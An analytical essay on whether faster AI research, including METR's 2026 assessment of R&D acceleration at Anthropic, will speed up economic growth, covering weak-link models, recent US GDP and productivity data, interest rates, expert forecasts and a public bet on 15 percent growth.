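In a public report that August, Anthropic also estimated that AI had significantly increased its overall pace, but had not yet doubled it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the unpublished version, which METR read, and added that it might plausibly have passed that mark.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the first detailed outside check. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to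 2.8).

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The choice of index also matters. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and multi-step tasks than Epoch's, which gives mathematics more weight at the top. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding matters more for starting a loop.

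Progress in AI can speed up without AI causing it. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, when companies began to build reasoning models, long before AI did much AI research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the new acceleration and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. On those figures, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Even if they overstated the gain several times over, much of it doesn't carry through from individual tasks to the progress of the models.

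The staff's answer was also double what colleagues had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. A doubling of research effort meets Cunningham and colleagues' threshold only if it comes within about 4.5 index points. The index has risen about 15 points a year since 2024. At twice that pace, it would rise 4.5 points in about two months. If the polls were three months apart, the gain was again about 9 percent a point, below the threshold but not by much. Informal polls can't support a firmer conclusion, and they measure people's productivity, not the whole laboratory's.

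METR also found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from this that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The extrapolation goes further than the data, because METR measured a higher pace in a company whose staff and chips were also growing, and a self-sustaining loop needs the pace to keep rising without that growth.

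Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

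## Bottlenecks: why a fast loop may not speed up the economy

Most of what people buy is not AI research, so faster AI research may not speed up the rest of the economy. A hospital needs nurses, beds and drug trials as well as software, and a shortage of any one of them limits what the others can achieve. Economists call these constraints weak links. Because of them, an economist can expect AI to become extraordinarily capable and still expect GDP to grow at about its usual rate for decades.

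### Perfecting one task out of two

Suppose an economy's output depends equally on two tasks, calculating and caring for people. More of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other, so output is the harmonic mean of the two amounts:

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

With 100 units of each task, output is 100. If machines raise calculating (x) to 1,000 units while caring (y) stays at 100, output rises to 182. Raising calculating another thousandfold adds only 18, and even infinite calculating would bring output to only 200.

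With ten equally important tasks, perfecting nine of them raises output tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and it can rise no further unless the tenth improves. Most of the gain comes late, since perfecting the first task raises output by 11 percent and perfecting the ninth doubles it.

The harmonic mean is the case in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, equals 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for any value below 1. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of today's costs, output rises by a factor of

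(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs perfected | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

The first two rows are Jones and Tonetti's own examples. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so an AI that supplied unlimited free software would make the country 1 or 2 percent richer. For the second row, they assume that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to work that a person could do remotely at a computer. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, perfecting all of that work raises GDP by less than a fifth. If σ were 1, perfecting even one task would make output infinite.

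The table holds the number of people in every other job constant. If everyone who did cognitive work moved into other jobs and, given the same equipment, did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48 percent instead of 19 percent. In the ten-task example, output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold if people had done all ten tasks and then all moved into the last one. Erdil and Besiroglu's large gains from partial automation rely on this kind of movement. The answer therefore depends about as much on how many programmers can become good nurses, and how quickly, as it does on the elasticity.

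### Why spending drifts to what machines can't do

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying both, a growing share of their money goes to whatever has the slowest productivity growth.

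In the two-task economy, people at first spend half their money on calculating. Once calculating is 100 times as plentiful, it takes only 1 percent of spending, because its price has fallen by a much larger factor than the amount bought has risen. GDP growth weights each activity by its share of spending, so the first doubling of calculating added 33 percent to output, while another doubling after the hundredfold rise adds half a percent.

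Computers have followed this pattern so far. Jones observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than people did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. With σ above 1, it should have kept rising as computing got cheaper. However, the figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the boom in AI data centers.

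### Seventy years of automation, as judged by a chatbot

Jones and Tonetti used US growth since 1950 to quantify the weak links. In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. No statistical agency records how many tasks machines took over in each decade, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and judge how much of each one machines did at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". By the tool's estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

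Switching a task to a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. People's improvement and all other sources of TFP growth together came to about zero. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

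They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, spending on those tasks would have shrunk, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42 percent.

These numbers are not settled. The earlier abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the economists' February talk, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The March draft includes a warning that the numbers may change. Its robustness checks are more worrying, because if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, the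 3.6-point minimum falls to 0.1 and the data no longer show that machines drove growth.

### Two futures from one set of equations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the research loop and let better machines take over more tasks in both factories and laboratories. They assume ideas get harder to find at roughly the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, which corresponds to a return to research of about one third.

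In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

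The slow version can end in three different ways, though the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. If people must do 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They chose that figure "via introspection". If machines take over every task, growth explodes. If people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, growth climbs very slowly toward 19 percent a year.

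The 19 percent figure is doubtful because it is very sensitive to Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of the strength of the whole loop, which is much like the largest eigenvalue in the network of Davidson and colleagues. With population growing at 1 percent a year, long-run growth is Φ/(1−Φ) percent. Their value for private business, 0.95, gives 19 percent. A value of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and at 1 or more growth has no limit. They also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from the pace of automation and the elasticity σ. In that shortcut, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 takes Φ from just below 1 to about 1.1. The cautious version is therefore close to explosive growth, and its growth stays moderate this century because it rises slowly.

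Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, discusses a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, a higher figure than in the March draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

### The pace of automation as the crux

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the split between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. That describes how the two camps argue, but the equations point to a more specific explanation. Jones and Tonetti count 19 percent of tasks as still done by people. If machines cut that to 5 percent, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and capital keeps its present share of income, output per worker rises 6.7-fold with σ at 0.3 and 28-fold with σ at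 0.6. The growth rate depends on how long this takes.

| Pace of automation | Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Years to go from 19% to 5% | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 79 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 32 | 6.2% | 11% |
| A 15-year transition | 8.9% | 15 | 14% | 25% |

The first row can be checked against actual growth. US output per worker has grown a little over 2 percent a year. At the measured pace of automation, σ = 0.3 gives about that rate, while σ = 0.6 gives nearly twice as much. If σ is 0.6, machines must have taken over tasks more slowly than ChatGPT judged, or something else held productivity back. In either case, automation would have to run at about four times its historical pace to produce growth of 10 percent a year. The choice of σ has little effect on that multiple.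 The main dispute is over how much faster AI can take over the tasks people still do, though σ still limits the gains if AI can't take over all of them.

Estimates of σ differ because researchers interpret the same literature differently. Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of substitution between capital and labor in aggregate as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. They cite a survey that found an average of 0.3 and two recent studies that found ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu used higher estimates and called 0.33 pessimistic. If the recent studies are right about capital and labor, 0.3 for tasks is plausible but at the low end.

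Potlogea and Ho argue from simulations with Epoch's GATE model that Baumol effects are overrated, because growth took off well before full automation and usually still accelerated a lot under much tighter bottlenecks. But this result again depends mostly on the speed of automation. The one-time gain from automating 30 percent of tasks would sustain 20 percent growth for about five years at GATE's σ of 0.6, and for less than three at σ = 0.3. Potlogea and Ho also object that a modeler who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal is forcing the result. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to a modeler who assumes that automation will eventually be complete.

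They call their position a "third way", which rejects near-certainty in either direction about whether growth above 30 percent a year is possible this century. They give probabilities above 99 percent and below 1 percent as examples of overconfidence, so their position allows a wide range of estimates.

Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to their network of research sectors and find that growth is still explosive if task automation advances fast enough. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year gives only steady growth, so "fast enough" roughly means that the fraction keeps rising. Their finding is therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's, whose computer version produces explosive growth for the same reason. So the case for explosive growth needs evidence about the pace of automation, which was an assumption in the six-year simulation.

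### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Fast automation is not enough to justify claims that AI will soon bring growth above 10 percent. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) list five assumptions that they say must all hold. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they show that an ordinary Solow model with harmless-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. They limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years. For that period they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely, and they have bet money on a related prediction. Their forecast doesn't conflict with the third way, which is about the whole century.

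The first assumption on their list is fast, economy-wide automation. The computer industry automated faster than any other industry Jones and Tonetti studied, but if the whole economy automated at that pace, growth would be only about 6 percent at σ = 0.3. They also name work that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. The optimists' best answer is that past machines did one job each, while a general AI could take over thousands of desk jobs at once. In software, the pace of automation has already risen substantially. The answer is much weaker for building work and nursing, where someone first has to make the robots. Of the five assumptions, this one looks the least likely to hold within 15 years.

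Faster growth also requires consumers to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas list what could draw money away: messy jobs, goods that people value for the human relationship, scarce physical inputs, and anything else people want that machines can't fully make. This is Baumol's argument from the buyer's side, and it is more sensitive to σ than the other four. If machines perfected tasks worth 90 percent of costs over 15 years, and nobody changed jobs, growth would average about 7 percent at σ = 0.3 and 26 percent at σ = 0.6. In the second case, growth could still briefly reach double digits even if spending drifted toward human work. Physical inputs are already scarce in places. The Business Times' *AI faces US$6 trillion test to justify data centres* (2026) reports shortages of transformers, water and power, and local opposition that blocked or delayed $68 billion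 of US data center projects in a single quarter.

Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Growth models usually assume both, because whatever households don't consume becomes investment. In practice, firms hold back when they don't expect customers. AI companies have so far been willing to build ahead of demand, according to figures from the consulting firm Bain reported in The Business Times. By 2031 the industry would need $6 trillion of revenue a year to justify its data centers, and existing services may supply $1.8 trillion. The missing $4.2 trillion is roughly 4 percent of today's world output. Bain's lead author thinks that paying for the construction would take about one extra percentage point of world growth a year, which is demanding but still far from double-digit growth. Bain also expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach at most $1.5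 trillion a year by 2031, a small fraction of the $25 trillion that is optimal for 2025 in the GATE model.

Moll and Imas's fourth condition is that no AI-driven cyberattacks destroy economic value on a large scale. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because breaking one link can do great damage, as when someone uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In the weak-link formula with σ = 0.3, unlimited free software raises GDP by about 1 percent, but a 90 percent cut in software output would lower GDP by about half until repairs were complete, if nothing could replace the lost software. A real outage would probably do less damage, since firms keep backups and can return to paper for a while. An attack lowers the level of output, so it would spoil 15 years of growth only if attacks recurred or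 governments responded by restricting AI. Of the five conditions, this one looks the least binding in an ordinary year but the most damaging if it fails.

The last condition is explosive technological progress because AI automates research. Research has weak links of its own, such as clinical trials and experiments that take months. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes work by the economist Benjamin Jones that applies Baumol's argument to the steps of research that are hard to improve. The paper also models the incentive problem that Aghion, Jones and Jones raised, in which AI helps rivals take an inventor's profits. Firms in the model first use AI to attempt more radical inventions. Past a certain level of automation, some return to safer, smaller ones, though these may come often enough to keep knowledge growing faster. The paper also cites a study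 of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. One would expect this pattern if narrow capabilities improved faster than broad ones, but the study can't show whether the narrowing reduces growth.

This fifth condition does not seem strictly necessary, because cheap enough machine workers could bring double-digit growth through investment alone. Explosive research is one way to make machines that cheap, but years of ordinary progress in chips and robotics could also do it. Growth could therefore still reach double digits with only the other four conditions, but later, and that delay matters for Moll and Imas's claim because it covers the next 10 to 15 years.

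## Checking the models against data, markets and forecasters

If growth had begun to accelerate, output per hour of work would rise faster each year, and capital would take a growing share of income because machines would be doing more of the work. Nordhaus looked for both signs and found little evidence of them by 2021, according to Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025). There are more possible signs now, but most of them also have ordinary explanations.

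### US growth and productivity in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Output rose by about 1 percent during the quarter itself. The annual rate had been 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The government's first estimate for the third quarter, published four weeks earlier, was 3.4 percent. In a mild acceleration that raised growth by 0.2 points a year, growth would take four and a half years to rise by as much as this 0.9-point revision.

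Quarterly figures can't confirm a mild acceleration, but they can count against the models that predict the fastest growth. GATE's default settings produce 23 percent growth in 2027, which would require output to rise by more than 5 percent every quarter, about five times as fast as in the third quarter of 2026.

Productivity figures are closer to what the models describe. In the same quarter, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew 3.7 percent while hours worked barely changed. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

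Productivity has been growing faster than in the 2010s, and the improvement of 0.7 points a year is about what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, and it hasn't been speeding up. Growth over the latest year was close to the average for the period, even after allowing for the later GDP revision, which should add roughly a quarter of a point to the yearly figure.

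Labor's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fits the second of Nordhaus's signs, a rising share for capital. However, labor's share has been falling since about 2000, so recent AI can't have caused most of the decline.

### Building data centers and using them

AI can raise GDP in two ways, and the headline figure combines them. Building a data center counts as investment in the quarter when the work takes place, even if nobody ever uses it. Using AI raises GDP only if people and firms produce more with it, and that gain should appear in output per hour.

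Construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If a country spends $100 billion on data centers one year and $150 billion in each of the next two, this spending adds $50 billion to GDP growth in the second year and nothing in the third.

Much of the recent growth came from construction and equipment. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, with information-processing equipment up 37.4 percent, software up 9.6 percent and research and development up 7.5 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Consumer spending also grew 3.8 percent, so AI was not the only source of growth.

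Some of the money and workers for AI investment came from other parts of the economy. Home building fell 3.3 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centers crowded it out, while Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates. The National Memo's opinion piece *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years and that some businesses can't find construction workers. It also attributes much of the consumer spending to stock market gains, because wages have hardly outpaced inflation.

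According to the same piece, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent, after falling for decades. This matters for the investment loop because fast growth in those models depends on machine workers becoming cheap, and for now the boom itself is pushing hardware prices up. Better software can still make AI's work cheaper, but only if it cuts costs faster than hardware prices raise them.

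### "92 percent of growth"

In the autumn of 2025, many articles repeated a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. Without it, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Fortune, 2025). Readers could easily conclude that AI was keeping the American economy growing.

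Statisticians split GDP growth into contributions from consumer spending, investment, government spending and trade, and Furman divided this category's contribution by total GDP growth. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6 percent in that half-year, so the category contributed about 1.5 percentage points.

Contributions can be negative, however, so the positive ones can add up to far more than 100 percent of growth. If technology investment adds 1.5 points, consumer spending adds 1.0 and everything else subtracts 0.9, growth is 1.6 percent. It is then correct to say both that technology accounts for 94 percent of growth and that consumers account for 63 percent.

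The share is also unstable because the total is so small. The government has repeatedly revised growth for that half-year. The table keeps the contribution at 1.5 points, although revisions may have changed that too.

| Estimate of growth in the first half of 2025 | Annual rate | Technology investment's share |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, summer 2025 | 1.2% | about 120% |
| September 2025, used for the claim | 1.6% | 92% |
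| November 2026 | 2.0% | about 70% |

The first row comes from the Washington think tank CEPR, the second from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) and the third from the chart in Brown's article.

Imports are the most important omission from Furman's figure. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If an American company buys a server for $100 and $60 of its value comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60 and GDP rises by $40. Furman's figure includes the full $100, while the $60 is subtracted in the trade category with all other imports. If 40 percent of the increase in technology investment had come from abroad, its net contribution would have been about 0.9 points, or a little over half of growth.

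The effect of computer imports on growth is hard to see in total imports for the half-year. CEPR calculates that imports overall subtracted 4.66 points from growth in the first quarter, when firms were stocking up before new tariffs, and added 5.18 points in the second. These nearly cancel, regardless of what happened to computer imports. The effect is easier to see in 2026. Rainey reports that a surge in imports of AI-related goods reduced third-quarter growth, and The National Memo puts the real trade deficit at $1.32 trillion a year, close to its record.

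The category is also a poor match for AI. It includes ordinary laptops and accounting software but leaves out the buildings and power supply of data centers. Furman pointed out that the claim doesn't account for what would have happened without the boom. He thought the economy probably would still have grown. Some of the workers, money and electricity would have gone into other things.

The boom may still be important, but the 92 percent figure measures spending on equipment, so it can't show whether AI has made anyone more productive.

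### Why big gains on tasks don't show up in the totals

Evidence of productivity gains is strongest in software development, but there too the gains shrink between coding and the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. It found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases rose only 30 percent and downloads showed no matching increase.

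A weak-link calculation can reproduce the first drop. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 for writing code and 64 for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the same team produces 30 percent more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. The split of hours is invented, but it shows how coding can become 2.8 times as fast while releases rise by only 30 percent.

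The effect on national output is smaller still. With software at 2 percent of GDP, 30 percent more of it would add 0.6 percent to GDP over three years, or 0.2 points of growth a year, if the extra releases were as valuable as the old ones. The flat downloads suggest that they were worth less.

Many firms also don't use AI yet. The share of businesses that reported using it in a large Census Bureau survey rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, or about 6 points a year, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. If a firm became 5 percent more productive when it started using AI, new adopters would add 0.3 points to national productivity growth each year. To add a full point, each would have to gain about 17 percent. The effect could be larger, because big firms adopt more than small ones and existing users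 find more uses. But raising national productivity growth by several points would take very large gains per firm or much faster adoption.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another kind of test, because prices today depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). A person who expects to be much richer in twenty years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders become scarce and rates rise.

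Economists usually write the relationship as

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

Impatience is the real interest rate people would require even if their incomes were constant. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1 percent, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent.

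Expecting AI to kill people should raise real interest rates, just as expecting it to speed up growth should. If people thought AI had a 2 percent chance of killing them each year, they would value future money less, and rates would rise by about 2 percentage points. High rates would therefore not show which outcome investors expected, but low rates would suggest that they expected neither.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

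Rates have risen since. The yield on ten-year US government bonds went up about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026, according to The National Memo. Its author says the usual explanation is AI spending but suggests that investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. The rise is not adjusted for inflation, which Brown puts at 3.8 percent and rising, so the real rate may have gone up by less. Even if the whole rise were real, the formula would imply about one extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years.

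How much the test can detect depends on how sure investors are that growth will speed up. With γ at 1, if they were certain of 2 percent growth for twenty years and then 10 percent for ten, the 30-year real rate would be 2.7 points higher than with steady 2 percent growth. If they gave that path a one-in-four chance and otherwise expected steady 2 percent growth, the rate would be only about half a point higher. An extra dollar is worth much less to investors in a rich future, so the price of a bond depends mostly on the futures in which growth stays ordinary. A half-point rise is easy to miss among the other movements in interest rates.

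Uncertainty further weakens the signal from interest rates. On a Capitol Forum conference call, the finance economist Jessica Wachter described a calculation with a 50 percent chance, in each of two years, of another AI boom as large as the present one. She calls two booms in a row "the singularity", although output stays finite. In a calculation of this type, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people facing such large risks also want safe assets. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

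Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean goods that don't exist yet as well as more of what people already buy. Someone who expects a life-extending treatment in 2045 has a reason to save for it. Workers who expect machines to push down their wages would also save more, which would lower rates. Meanwhile, few people seem to borrow to spend more now because they fear the end of the world.

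Low long-term interest rates are decent evidence that few investors were confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that investors ruled it out. Investors' expectations can also be wrong.

### Why the long acceleration stopped

The best historical argument for explosive growth is that world economic growth accelerated for thousands of years, as Kremer and Roodman found. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) compares this with the steady growth of the most advanced countries over the past 150 years. He argues that one theory explains both, because for most of history people, tools and technology could all increase when output did.

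In the Solow model, a 1 percent gain in technology today eventually raises output by about 1.5 percent, because only capital grows in response. In a farming society, population grew too, because extra food meant more surviving children. If land accounted for a quarter of production and both people and tools grew in step with output, each round of added output would be three quarters as large as the one before, and the same gain in technology would eventually raise output by 4 percent. The larger population would then find more ideas, as in Kremer's model.

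Population stopped following output when family sizes fell, a change known as the demographic transition. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted their population curve to data from before that change took full effect, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and about 8 billion people are alive.

According to Davidson's explanation, growth accelerates when every important input can grow along with output. AI workers might be such an input, but the historical record can't establish that they will be, because no past economy had machines that could replace people in general. The record does support Trammell and Korinek's view that steady growth isn't a law of nature, since that steadiness depended on a limited supply of workers.

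### What forecasters expect

Predictions that growth was about to speed up have failed before. Around 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared his claim with quarterly growth from 2002 to 2024 and found that growth had not accelerated.

Cunningham's compendium of growth forecasts, the source of several of the modest estimates above, also lists figures as high as 30 extra points of growth a year. The highest figures come from scenarios rather than forecasts. Korinek and Suh's 18 points come from a scenario in which machines learn to do every task within 20 years, after which wages fall by about 85 percent. The 30 points are GATE's output under its default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that he doesn't expect growth that fast in the United States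 over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) converts a similar range, from 0.1 to 30 percent, into a gap of almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035, but much of that gap is the difference between forecasts and GATE's scenario.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents all forecast US growth, first overall and then under the same three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

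| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Typical 10–90 percent range for the row above | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same years, but only slightly above recent growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they mostly cited slow adoption, an aging population, trade conflicts, and shortages of chips and energy. Several compared AI with electricity and personal computers, which took decades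 to raise productivity.

The low growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are the most surprising result. AI that outperforms people at most work is close to the full automation that produces growth of 20 or 30 percent in some models, yet the median economist expects 3.5 percent. The wording may be part of the explanation, because an ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a person. In the investment loop, a machine that costs as much as the worker it replaces is far too expensive to cause explosive growth. Respondents who took the condition literally could therefore assume the scenario and still forecast ordinary growth.

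Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Cunningham had argued the reverse. Their survey is better evidence than impressions from conferences, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 while its longer forecasts are for the late 2040s. Two people who agree about 2030 may still disagree about what AI can do by 2045, and this would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics.

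The sample also limits the result. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, and the final group of 69 economists included only two from the list of well-known names. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to economists whose experience level or continent was underrepresented, which made little difference. But this weighting can't correct for opinions that make people more or less willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire about AI.

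### Betting on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho.

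Each quarter is compared with the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. Another clause excludes AI systems from the population if statisticians ever start counting them as people. The United States economy has grown by 15 percent in a year only during the mobilization for the Second World War.

The bet would be fair in dollars if explosive growth had a 20 percent chance, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower. This is approximate because a dollar matters less to people when they are richer, which is also why expected growth affects interest rates. If the economy booms, Moll will probably be richer and will miss his $40,000 less. MacAskill may value the winnings for other reasons, since he would have Moll pay them to a charity working on AI safety or governance.

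The threshold also allows both sides to be partly wrong. If growth were 12 percent a year from 2030, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas had wrongly forecast that double-digit growth was extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. An acceleration that began in 2034 would come too late to count.

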